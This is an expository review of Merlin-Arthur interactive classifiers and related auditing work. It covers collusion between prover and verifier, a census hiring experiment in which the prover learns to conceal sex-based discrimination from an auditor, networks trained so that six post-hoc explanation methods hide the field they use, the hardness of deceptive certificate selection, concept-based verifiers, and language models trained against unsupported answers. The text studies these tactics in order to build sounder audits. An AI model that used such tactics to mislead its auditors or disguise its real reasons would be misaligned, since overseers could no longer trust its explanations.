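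Results also varied more between training runs when masks were small. No strategy is perfect at that size, so Arthur alternates between good completeness and good soundness. Giving soundness more weight than completeness made training more stable. A fourth version, with one network per class that both helps and attacks, was much less stable.

The bound was never too high in the tests, which Wäldchen and colleagues take as evidence for their assumptions. This evidence is fairly weak. For very small masks, the bound is so low that it could hardly have failed. For larger masks, fewer images share each certificate, and a certificate that occurs only in its own image automatically counts as perfectly precise. Merlin also did not find a harmful set of features in these digits, but one could still exist.

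A separate experiment looked for collusion directly, using the digits 1 to 5. Suppose that counting the images that contain a certificate leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the digit, but Arthur is wrong only 2% of the time. An error rate that low is possible only if at most 0.18 bits of uncertainty remain once Arthur knows what Merlin chose. At least 0.82 bits must then have come from Merlin's choice of certificate, not from its content. In general, for $|C|$ classes and an error rate $P_e$, the amount of information that Merlin passes on through its choice is at least

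$$I_{\text{coop}}=\max\bigl(0,\;H(c\mid z)-H_b(P_e)-P_e\log(|C|-1)\bigr),$$

where $H(c\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that the certificate $z$ leaves when we ignore who chose it.

Without Morgana, Arthur made very few errors even with tiny masks, and $I_{\text{coop}}$ was well above zero, so Merlin and Arthur were colluding. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, $I_{\text{coop}}$ fell to zero even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors when it received only a few pixels. Sharma (2022) notes in *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, a set of slides on the same experiments, that Merlin tended to choose features unique to one class when Morgana was present. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison with the bound because they show the same classifier with and without the adversary.

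It is unclear how well the method works on richer images. In the 2023 research proposal *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan points out that the numerical tests had covered only MNIST and a set of census records, where the mutual information can be computed. In a preliminary trial on photographs of house numbers, the selected pixels highlighted the places where the digit 1 appeared. This shows the certificates were in a sensible place, but not how precise they were.

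## A hiring classifier that hides its reason from an auditor

In the digit experiments, neither the prover nor the verifier had a reason to hide anything. To model a firm that hides its discrimination, Wäldchen and colleagues also trained a classifier to select people by sex and gave Merlin an incentive to keep sex out of the certificates. Their theory predicts that the firm cannot keep the bias out of the certificates unless Morgana can fool Arthur or Arthur gets worse at telling men from women.

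### Training the prover to conceal sex

The experiment used UCI Census Income, a collection of US census records with 14 fields, such as age, occupation and hours worked per week. Researchers normally use it to predict income, but Wäldchen and colleagues made sex the class to predict, as if an employer wanted to accept every man and reject every woman. They removed marital status and relationship, which strongly correlate with sex, and one field that contained no useful information. This left 11 fields, including sex itself. They balanced the data so that men and women were equally common, with 19,564 records for training and 9,826 for testing.

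Arthur was a small neural network, and both provers were optimisers that searched each record separately. A certificate consisted of a single field. To make Merlin hide the bias, the researchers added a penalty to its loss:

$$L'_M=L_M+\beta\,\lVert s_{\text{sex}}\rVert,$$

where $s_{\text{sex}}$ is the part of the mask that covers the sex field. Merlin pays the penalty only if it sends that field, and a larger $\beta$ makes sending it more expensive. The weight $\gamma$ on Morgana's attacks was either 0, so that soundness did not matter, or 0.67, which was enough for a soundness of at least 90%.

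| Soundness weight $\gamma$ | Penalty $\beta$ | What Merlin sends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, hours per week for women | Arthur discriminates, but Morgana can fool it |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other fields | Accuracy falls to 45% |

The second row works like the punctuation code. Every record has an entry for education and one for hours per week, so Merlin can tell Arthur a person's sex by sending education for men and hours for women. An auditor who read only the certificates would conclude that the firm bases its decisions on schooling and working hours. But Morgana can send the hours of a man and the education of a woman, and Arthur then gets both wrong.

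Once Arthur has to withstand this attack, it can no longer use the choice of field as a signal. Merlin's loss explains the third row. If sending the sex field makes Arthur almost certain of the right class, sending it adds about 3.5 to Merlin's loss. With natural logarithms, hiding it adds more than that only if Arthur gives the right class a probability below about 3%. This evidently happened often enough for Merlin to reveal the field. With $\beta=10$, the probability would have to fall below 0.005%, so Merlin hides sex even though Arthur will often fail.

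Wäldchen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the accuracy of 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. Chance is 50% for a classifier that must choose between two classes, but Arthur may also answer "don't know". Its soundness was at least 90%, so it should have named the wrong sex in at most about 10% of cases, provided that Morgana missed few opportunities to mislead it. When Arthur named a sex, it was therefore right at least 45 times out of 55, or 82% of the time. A firm that acted on those answers would still discriminate, though against fewer people.

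The outcome also depends on which fields are in the data. When the data included marital status and relationship, the first three rows of the table stayed the same, but accuracy under the heavy penalty was 71% instead of 45%, and soundness did not fall. Merlin mostly sent the relationship field, which has values such as "husband" and "wife". The theory permits this because the field is informative about sex.

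### The same manipulation against post-hoc explanations

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task and explained them with six widely used post-hoc methods: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and Input × Gradient. Each gives every field a relevance score. The manipulated networks minimised

$$L+\beta_1\lVert r_{\text{sex}}\rVert-\beta_2\lVert r_{\text{other}}\rVert,$$

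where $L$ is the usual classification loss, $r_{\text{sex}}$ is the score that the method gives to sex, and $r_{\text{other}}$ contains the scores of all the other fields. Training thus rewarded the network for making sex look irrelevant and everything else look important.

| Network | Accuracy | Fields that the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the sex field | 100% | Mainly sex |
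| Ordinary, without the sex field | 75% | Education and hours per week |
| Manipulated, with the sex field | About 98% | Mainly fields other than sex |

The manipulated network is almost as accurate as the one that discriminates openly, but its explanations hide the field that makes this accuracy possible. The best accuracy without that field was 75%. All six methods failed in this way.

Most of these explanation methods depend on how the output would respond to small changes in a field. In real records, the sex field takes only two values, so a network's output can be almost flat around each value and change sharply between them, where there are no records. Unlike the classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP, this attack doesn't need to recognise an auditor's queries.

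The Merlin-Arthur classifier closes this gap because both provers select fields from real records. Strange behaviour by Arthur can affect people only if it occurs on certificates that real records contain, and Morgana can find and use those certificates.

The comparison is still somewhat uneven. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a separate network against each of the six post-hoc methods and picked the best penalty weights, so the manipulator knew which method the auditor would use. They did not report whether one network can fool all six methods at once. They also tried only a few penalties on Merlin, in a game where each certificate was a single field.

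### An auditor with its own adversary

Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require commercial classifiers, for instance in hiring, to have high completeness and soundness. The audit would run as follows:

1. The firm makes its decisions with a Merlin-Arthur classifier and gives the auditor access to Arthur, the applicants' records and the certificates.
2. The auditor treats the firm's past decisions as the correct classes.
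3. The auditor runs its own Morgana on the records and counts how often it can make Arthur reverse a decision.
4. If this rarely happens, the auditor inspects the certificates for protected attributes, such as race or sex, and for fields that strongly correlate with them.

The second step avoids an argument about who deserved the job. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, notes that it also makes completeness perfect, since the classifier always agrees with its own decisions. The audit therefore tests whether the certificates are informative about what the firm decided, not whether the decisions were good.

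For a rejected applicant, soundness means that nothing in her record would have persuaded Arthur to accept her. Suppose Arthur accepts anyone whose certificate is a doctorate, and Merlin sends the doctorates of men but not those of women. The auditor's Morgana can send a rejected woman's doctorate, and Arthur accepts her. Every such case lowers the measured soundness, but a firm that needs a soundness of only 90% could treat up to 10% of rejected applicants this way and still pass.

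The third step works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as good at searching as the firm's Merlin. Suppose a certificate contains seven of a record's 14 fields, so there are 3,432 possible certificates, and 20% of rejected applicants have exactly one certificate that would get them accepted. An auditor that tries all 3,432 measures a soundness of 80%. An auditor that tries 100 at random has about a 3% chance of finding the right one for each of these applicants, so it measures a soundness of about 99.4% and would approve the same classifier.

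Records this small are common in recruitment and criminal justice. For images or long documents, which are too large to search exhaustively, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest keeping Morgana at least as strong as Merlin by running an optimiser for more steps or from more starting points. The auditor therefore has to know what kind of prover the firm uses and match the firm's computing budget, which could be difficult if the firm is large. If the auditor's adversary is too strong, the firm's certificates may look less informative than they are, but this is a safer error than overrating them.

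### Deception as a problem on a graph

Merlin and Arthur can exploit a high asymmetric feature correlation (AFC) even against a perfect adversary, as they did with the fish and the fruit. But the firm must first find a suitable set of certificates, and Wäldchen asked how hard that search is.

Wäldchen describes the data as a graph with three groups of vertices: the data points in the class, the data points outside it, and the certificates. An edge joins each data point to every certificate it contains. In the hiring example, the class consists of the accepted applicants. Merlin assigns each accepted applicant one of the certificates in their record, and Arthur decides which certificates to accept. The adversary does not appear in the graph, because Wäldchen assumes it always finds a certificate that fools Arthur if one exists.

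Two kinds of precision now come apart. An auditor can work out the precision of all the certificates that Arthur accepts, taken as a group. If the two classes are equally large, and $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the completeness and soundness errors, this group precision is

$$\Pr(A)=1-\frac{\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s}.$$

The auditor wants to know $\Pr(M)$, the average precision of the individual certificates Merlin sends. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the group precision is 0.99 but the average precision is 0.5.

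A dishonest firm wants $\Pr(M)$ to be low while the audit results look good. Wäldchen calls this problem deceptive certificate selection:

$$\text{maximise } 1-\Pr(M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{completeness}\ge 1-\epsilon_c,\;\; \text{soundness}\ge 1-\epsilon_s.$$

### Why the search is hard

The proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also solve the densest-$k$-subgraph problem, which is known to be hard. That problem is to find the $k$ vertices of a graph with the most edges between them, such as the group of ten people in a social network with the most friendships among them.

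Wäldchen turns any such graph into a dataset. Each vertex becomes a rejected applicant. Each edge becomes two accepted applicants, who have two certificates in common:

- **An honest certificate** occurs only in the records of these two accepted applicants, so its precision is 1.
- **A deceptive certificate** also occurs in the records of the two rejected applicants at the ends of the edge, so its precision is 0.5.

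If Merlin always sent honest certificates, Arthur would never make a mistake, so Merlin has to send deceptive ones to lower the precision. The permitted completeness error is so small that Arthur must accept everything Merlin sends. Each deceptive certificate therefore lets the adversary fool Arthur on two rejected applicants. The permitted soundness error is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of vertices, so Merlin can expose at most $k$ rejected applicants. Merlin does best by exposing the $k$ applicants whose vertices have the most edges between them, because it can then use the deceptive certificate for each of those edges.

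For a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges, and $k=10$, the dataset has 100 rejected and 600 accepted applicants, and soundness must be at least 90%. If ten of the vertices are all joined to each other, they have 45 edges between them, and Merlin can send deceptive certificates for the 90 accepted applicants who belong to those edges. This lowers the average precision to 0.925. Ten vertices picked at random would have about three edges between them, for a precision of about 0.995, so the firm's success depends on finding the ten that are all joined.

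Since finding the densest group exactly is NP-hard, finding the best deception is too. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find it in polynomial time for every dataset.

A firm may be content with a deception that is merely good, so Wäldchen also considers approximate solutions. An algorithm from 2010 can always find a group of $k$ vertices within a factor of about $n^{1/4}$ of the highest possible density. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better. It builds on the difficulty of telling a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden an unusually dense group. The dataset in the proof has $m$ certificates, where $m$ is at most about $n^2$, and $n^{1/4}$ is the same as $(n^2)^{1/8}$. If the conjecture holds, then for any $\epsilon>0$ no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a deception within a factor of

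$$m^{1/8-\epsilon}$$

of the best one. With 100 million certificates, $m^{1/8}$ is 10. If the best deception lowers the average precision from 1 to 0.5, an efficient algorithm might then manage only 0.95.

In a second version of the problem, closer to what a firm would want, the firm decides how uninformative its certificates should be and then tries to keep the soundness error as low as possible, so that the auditor notices nothing. The factor is then about $m^{1/4}$, or 100 for 100 million certificates. If the lowest possible soundness error were 0.1%, an efficient algorithm might get no lower than 10%, which an auditor would notice. This result relies on a stronger conjecture, which extends Dense-vs-Random to hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two vertices.

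The conjectures matter because NP-hardness has been proved only for finding the exact optimum. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, report that nobody has proved it NP-hard to approximate the densest-$k$-subgraph problem even within a factor of 1.001. They list three other assumptions that would rule out every constant factor. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models proved one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, false in October 2026. The refutation does not affect the other two or Dense-vs-Random, all of which concern polynomial-time algorithms, but it shows that an assumption can support many hardness results and still be wrong.

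### What hardness does not rule out

Wäldchen warns that the theorem does not yet rule out deception. One reason is that, in the worst case, the true loss of precision exceeds the loss the auditor can measure by a factor of order $m$. With 50 million fish and 50 million fruits, the measurable loss is 0.00000002 and the true loss is 0.5. If the true loss were 10 times smaller, it would still be 2.5 million times the measurable loss.

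Wäldchen replies that the two need not be close, since certificates with a precision of 0.95 would be useful even if the audit suggested 0.99999998. He concludes that Merlin's certificates will be informative. That would follow if the hardness applied to the dataset at hand, but the theorem covers only the worst case. Every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, and the firm's dataset may not be one of them. In the fish and fruit example, anyone who looks at the pictures can spot the deceptive strategy. Wäldchen points out that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning handles it routinely. He suggests proving hardness for average cases, which would require knowing what the graphs of real datasets look like.

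A further problem is that the theorem is about a deceiver who receives a dataset and has to search it, whereas in the proposed audit the firm partly creates the dataset, because its own decisions determine who belongs to which class. If the firm hides a structure in the data, that structure may be hard for anyone but the firm to find.

### Why Arthur must not hear both sides at once

Collusion would be easier if the auditor showed Arthur the firm's certificate and the auditor's own counter-evidence together, as in a debate. In the example with pairs of numbers, Arthur was always right in a debate, even though a single number was not evidence for either class.

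Wäldchen and colleagues calculate how much worse the same pair of colluders does when Arthur has to judge each number alone. Arranged so that neighbours share a number, the data points alternate between the classes:

| Data point | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 6) | (7, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The best code fails on every third one of these points. For example, Arthur can answer "class −1" to a 2 or a 3, "class 1" to a 5 or a 6, and "don't know" to a 4 or a 7. Arthur then classifies (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4) and (7, 6) correctly with Merlin's help, and Morgana cannot fool it on them. On (3, 2) and (5, 6), Merlin fails and Morgana succeeds. Both error rates are therefore 1/3, which any audit would detect. In the debate, both were zero.

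The AFC of this dataset is 2, and the bound guarantees a precision of only 1/6. This guarantee is weak but correct, since the true precision is 1/2. In the debate, error rates of zero would have suggested that the certificates were perfectly informative. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a similar guarantee for debate would need stronger restrictions on the data or on Arthur's strategy. An auditor using their method should therefore submit its certificates to Arthur separately, without revealing who sent them.

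### Proxies that pass the audit

A classifier can pass every part of the audit and still discriminate through a proxy, a field that stands in for a protected attribute. In the census experiment, the researchers trained a classifier only to separate men from women. When Merlin sent "relationship", the certificate was informative, Arthur's decision depended on it, and Morgana could not exploit it, so the classifier passed.

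The adversary removes only the correlations that Merlin creates by choosing what to send. Correlations already in the data remain and count as real evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that society has to decide whether using such a field amounts to discrimination. They note that other interpretability tools share the problem, and they point to attempts to adapt interactive classification so that it selects causal features.

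An auditor can at least measure how strongly a certificate indicates a protected attribute such as sex, by counting how many of the people who share the certificate are men. The answer is obvious for "husband", but most fields will indicate sex less clearly. Even without access to sex, marital status or relationship, the ordinary network identified a person's sex 75% of the time, mainly from education and working hours. Banning every field that correlates with sex would leave an employer with little information on which to base a decision.

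The certificates also don't show why a firm uses a field. Suppose two firms accept only applicants who have worked long hours, one because its shifts are long and the other because it wants to hire men. If they make the same decisions about the same applicants, their certificates and error rates can be identical, and an auditor would need other evidence to tell which firm has which reason.

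## The Neural Concept Verifier, from pixels to named concepts

An auditor who receives the census field "relationship" as a certificate can see what it refers to, but the pixels of a photograph have no names. Turan and colleagues argue that this causes two problems for Merlin-Arthur classifiers. Training is difficult on large images, because both provers have to search a vast number of possible masks while Arthur keeps changing. Even when training succeeds, the masks explain little. In computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the selected pixels often covered whole objects or parts of the background, so a reader could not tell whether colour, shape or size had mattered.

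The Neural Concept Verifier (NCV) uses the same game with concepts instead of pixels. For a photograph of a cowboy hat, Merlin might send the words "fedora", "rodeo" and "boots", each with a number showing how well it fits the picture.

### How NCV classifies an image

NCV works in three steps:

1. A concept extractor converts the image into a list of scores. Its developers trained it beforehand, and it does not change during the game.
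2. Merlin selects a fixed number of concepts from the list.
3. Arthur receives only these concepts and their scores, and answers with a class or "don't know".

In training and testing, Morgana selects the same number of concepts to lead Arthur to a wrong class.

For photographs, the extractor is CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, and Merlin may send 32 of them. For the computer-generated pictures, Turan and colleagues used the Neural Concept Binder, which learns without labels to split a picture into objects and describe each one. Merlin may send 12 of its 64 entries.

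Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also classify from concept scores, usually with a linear classifier, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. This makes them easy to interpret, but a linear classifier cannot represent some simple rules. Turan and colleagues created images with one to four shapes, each orange or blue, and tested whether classifiers could tell if exactly one shape was blue. Given a perfect description of every image, a linear classifier was right 68% of the time and a small neural network 98%. The linear classifier did worse because a weighted sum that rises with the first blue shape also rises with the second, when it should fall.

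NCV's Arthur is therefore a neural network. The drawback is that the certificate shows which concepts Arthur received but not how it combined them.

### Results on photographs

Turan and colleagues tested NCV on three sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 has small images of 100 kinds of objects, and ImageNet-1k has larger images in 1,000 classes. In COCOLogic, the class depends on a logical rule about what the photograph contains. The table shows completeness for the two Merlin-Arthur games and ordinary accuracy for the other classifiers.

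| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-Arthur game on pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| Linear CBM | 75.4% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| Nonlinear CBM | 79.3% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 (an ordinary image classifier) | 81.5% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| NCV | 83.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| NCV's Arthur with all 10,000 scores, before the game | 86.0% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

NCV's soundness was 99.99% on CIFAR-100, 99.9% on ImageNet-1k and 97.9% on COCOLogic. These figures mean little by themselves, because Arthur can reach 100% by always answering "don't know". The pixel game on CIFAR-100 comes close to this, with a soundness of 96.3% even though its Arthur failed to recognise 85% of the images.

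NCV's soundness is more impressive because its completeness is also fairly high. This soundness depends on training Arthur against Morgana. When Turan and colleagues trained him without her attacks, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet-1k and 51.8% on COCOLogic. Giving the attacks even a small weight restored soundness almost to its usual level.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the pixel game. On CIFAR-100, the pixel provers could send only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels. A CLIP score summarises the whole image, so 32 scores contain far more information than 32 pixels. On the computer-generated pictures, where the provers could send 1,500 of 16,384 pixels, the pixel game reached a completeness of about 97%, within three percentage points of NCV. Its failure on photographs may be due as much to the small masks as to the size of the images.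 Training the pixel game on CIFAR-100 took about 1.3 days, compared with 20 minutes for NCV.

CLIP also explains why NCV beats ResNet-50 on two of the datasets. The last row of the table shows Arthur's results with every score. When limited to 32 concepts, Arthur did 3 points worse on CIFAR-100, 10 on ImageNet-1k and 6 on COCOLogic. The CBMs in the table share NCV's vocabulary, but their input differs slightly because they get their scores from SpLiCE, a method that sets most of an image's scores to zero. On the computer-generated pictures, where all the concept models used the same extractor, NCV was less than one point ahead of the nonlinear CBM.

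Shorter certificates are easier to read but less accurate. On ImageNet-1k, completeness was 56.0% with 4 concepts and 69.0% with 64. Training can also be unstable. With 8 concepts on CIFAR-100, completeness averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so some runs evidently failed.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of the rule that defines the class. CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, the two sets of computer-generated images, contain deliberate shortcuts. For example, certain objects are grey cubes in the training images of one class, but this pattern is absent from the test images.

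Turan and colleagues added different numbers of clean images, which lack the shortcuts, to the training data. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images. The gap, in brackets, is how many points higher accuracy was on validation images with the shortcuts.

| Clean training images | NCV, Hans3 | Nonlinear CBM, Hans3 | NCV, Hans7 | Nonlinear CBM, Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2% (5.2) | 95.0% (3.7) | 92.2% (6.2) | 90.7% (7.4) |
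| 1% | 97.1% (2.3) | 94.8% (4.3) | 94.7% (3.5) | 92.7% (5.5) |
| 5% | 98.9% (0.7) | 96.1% (2.3) | 96.2% (2.2) | 95.2% (3.1) |
| 20% | 98.8% (0.6) | 98.1% (1.1) | 97.7% (0.9) | 97.0% (1.2) |

The linear CBM had the lowest test accuracy throughout. With no clean images, NCV relied on the shortcuts about as much as the other models. It still had the highest test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7, but on CLEVR-Hans3 the nonlinear CBM was slightly ahead, by less than the results varied between runs. Turan and colleagues write that NCV still had the highest test accuracy, without limiting the claim to CLEVR-Hans7.

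As with the proxies in the census records, the game does not protect against a correlation already in the data. If grey cubes occur only in the training images of one class, Morgana cannot send any from images of the other classes.

With 105 clean images, or 1%, NCV's gap on CLEVR-Hans3 fell by more than half, probably because some clean images from other classes contain the misleading feature. An ordinary classifier receives these images too, but Morgana looks for the misleading feature and sends it to Arthur without the evidence that would correct the mistake.

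### What remains of the guarantee

Turan and colleagues use the precision bound for Merlin-Arthur classifiers to motivate NCV but do not calculate it for their experiments. The bound depends on two quantities that nobody can estimate in general, the asymmetric feature correlation (AFC) and Morgana's relative success rate. Nor can anyone estimate precision itself by counting the images that share a certificate, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP score for "rodeo", let alone for 32 concepts.

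The large number of classes weakens the guarantee further. The theory covers two classes, so NCV's developers apply it to each class against all the others. On ImageNet-1k, about one image in 1,000 belongs to a given class, so the theory guarantees information only if the guaranteed precision exceeds 99.9%. That precision can never exceed completeness, which averages 67%. For a typical ImageNet class, the bound would therefore guarantee no information even if both unknown quantities had ideal values.

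Turan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if Arthur classifies correctly from it, Morgana cannot mislead Arthur, and the theorem's assumptions hold. This definition concerns how informative the certificate is. The 32 scores are also faithful in the usual sense of showing what the classifier used, since Arthur receives nothing else. But people read the concept names, which Arthur never uses, so "rodeo" is a faithful explanation in that sense only if the score labelled "rodeo" detects rodeos.

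### Names that nobody checks

The game doesn't test whether a concept's name matches what its score measures. For example, the "rodeo" score might be high for any picture with a brown hat. Merlin, Morgana and Arthur all use the same scores, so the wrong name would affect neither completeness nor soundness.

Turan and colleagues list the concepts that Merlin selected most often for six ImageNet classes. For cowboy hats these were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots", which make sense. For candles they were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The first two repeat the answer because the vocabulary still included class names, and "yen" has no obvious connection to candles. The researchers chose these six classes as clear examples and acknowledge that the concepts for other classes are not always as easy to interpret.

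Several studies suggest that concept names are often unreliable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a particular part, such as an arch on a monument. CLIP's average scores for the two groups were sometimes almost identical, and in 40% to 50% of cases it scored images without the part higher. It apparently recognised the class and gave high scores to whatever usually goes with it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared concept labels from several such models with those of experts. Some models did well on photographs of birds, but on a set of simple 3D shapes barely 30% of the labels from the best model, CLIP, agreed with the experts'.

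The SpLiCE scores used by the CBMs may be even less reliable. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) tested 174 concepts and found that an image with the concept scored higher than one without it 53.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In images that showed a concept, the concept's score was zero 92.7% of the time on average, because SpLiCE can describe a tiger with "tiger" and leave "animal" at zero. NCV avoids this particular problem by using the raw CLIP scores. A language model labelled the test images, so some labels may be wrong.

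Accuracy does not reveal bad names either. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts of linear CBMs with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. If $f(x)$ is the internal description of an image, the concept scores are $W_c f(x)$ and the classifier's output is

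$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),$$

which is just another linear classifier on $f(x)$. The concepts in the middle make almost no difference.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives examples in which another kind of CBM classified images correctly from one or two random concepts. In that design, each class has its own list of concepts, so the choice of list reveals the class, much as the punctuation code did. NCV uses a single list for all classes, so it can't reveal the class this way.

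It is less clear whether NCV would pass the test with random strings. Arthur is nonlinear, but the CLIP scores are a linear function of CLIP's description of the image. Merlin can pass on only 32 scores, which limits how much information about the class can leak, but 32 exact scores may be enough to identify a class whatever the concepts are called. Morgana would not expose this, because the scores are informative. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant and irrelevant concepts, but Turan and colleagues report no such comparison.

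Experts can also correct the extractor directly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method that uses expert labels for a small part of the data to adjust the concept scores of similar images. The method's concepts were substantially more accurate than those of models without expert labels, and they improved further as experts labelled more images.

### Retrieved documents as certificates

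Text doesn't have the naming problem, because people can read a selected sentence directly. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses the Merlin-Arthur game to train language models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and the model answers a question from them. Such models often answer even when the documents don't contain the answer.

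Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are a search procedure rather than trained networks. The procedure hides one sentence of the document at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin then hides the sentences whose absence leaves the right answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely. Each hides 60% of the text. Arthur learns to give the right answer from the full document and from Merlin's version. On Morgana's version, it may give the right answer or reply "Reject".

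The table shows soundness for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of questions. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the full document.

| Questions | Before training | Ordinary training | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 91% | 91% |

The difference was greatest on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer in its document, so ordinary training never rewards a refusal. Merlin-Arthur training gave lower completeness there than ordinary training (90% versus 98%) but slightly higher accuracy on the full documents (83% versus 80%). Two larger models showed the same pattern on SQuAD2.0 and HotpotQA. Results on TriviaQA were mixed, and the soundness of Qwen3-4B fell from 91% before training to 85% after.

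Deiseroth and colleagues also used the altered documents to train the search system, which then ranked the right document first 2 to 11 percentage points more often. They had weakened the system beforehand because the original was already close to perfect on these questions.

Unlike NCV's Arthur, a language model can answer from memory. Before training, the models were more likely to answer correctly when Morgana hid the entire document than when she hid part of it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the document, but it still counts towards soundness. Parcalabescu's later blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Bounding Hallucinations*, describes a stricter version in which Arthur must refuse to answer from Morgana's text. Across five sets of questions, models trained this way gave wrong answers from such texts 18 to 20 percentage points less often than after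 ordinary training.

Deiseroth and colleagues calculate a guarantee, but only by assuming that the AFC and Morgana's relative success rate are both about 1. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, they can then guarantee 0.28 bits of information. With the same completeness and soundness but an AFC of 6, as in the fish and fruit example, they could guarantee nothing.

A weak Morgana inflates the measured soundness, so the theorem implies that the guarantee would be too optimistic, whereas Parcalabescu writes that it would only be too pessimistic. The search procedure could miss chances to mislead Arthur when two sentences state the same fact, since hiding either one alone changes little. Somewhat reassuringly, Parcalabescu reports that its choices closely matched those of an exhaustive search.

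In August 2026 the developers tested a larger model on the case file for a German hydrogen pipeline. The model had to decide whether the project met each of 100 legal conditions, but the file did not contain the answer for 22 of them. After Merlin-Arthur training on other material, the model recognised that the answer was missing for 20 of the 22, compared with 11 after ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best overall accuracy of the systems tested, recognised 16.

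The model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15. But Opus 4.8 was more accurate overall, so the model must also have declined to answer at least 10 of the 78 questions that could be settled from the file. Each system attempted each question only once, and all the questions came from the same project.

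## ExpProof and proofs that an explanation was computed as promised

The audit proposed for Merlin-Arthur classifiers works only if the firm builds such a classifier and lets an auditor run it. A bank that turns down loan applicants may instead use an ordinary neural network and keep it secret. If the bank must give applicants an explanation, it has a reason to make that explanation flattering, since an applicant could use a revealing one to prove discrimination in court. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this situation. The bank is the prover, the applicant is the verifier, and the certificate is an explanation and a cryptographic proof that the bank computed it with an agreed method from a fixed model.

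### Why opposing interests spoil explanations

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the value of an explanation depends on who supplies it. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, and post-hoc methods can help them. A bank that has rejected an applicant wants an explanation the applicant can't contest. EU data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but doesn't make clear exactly what a firm must provide.

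A bank can shape its explanations without faking anything, because it chooses the explanation algorithm. For one person in a set of census records, SHAP assigned high importance to the first of 12 fields, while another method, DiCE, assigned the most to the ninth. The bank also sets the algorithm's parameters. LIME's output, for example, depends on how many altered copies of the input it draws and how quickly their weight falls with distance from the original.

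The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain even those predictions differently for each model. SHAP also needs reference data, a set of people to compare the applicant with. In an artificial example with two groups, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

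SHAP and DiCE measure different things, so their disagreement arguably does not make either of them wrong. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is the problem, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision and so nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong explanation. They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly.

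Customers can't easily expose false explanations by sharing their decisions and explanations with each other. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that are supposed to describe the model in a small region around the applicant. To check one, customers need the decisions on several people in that region. If the region covers half the population on each of 20 independent features, it contains about one person in a million, so even a million customers would have only about one case to check the explanation against.

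### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

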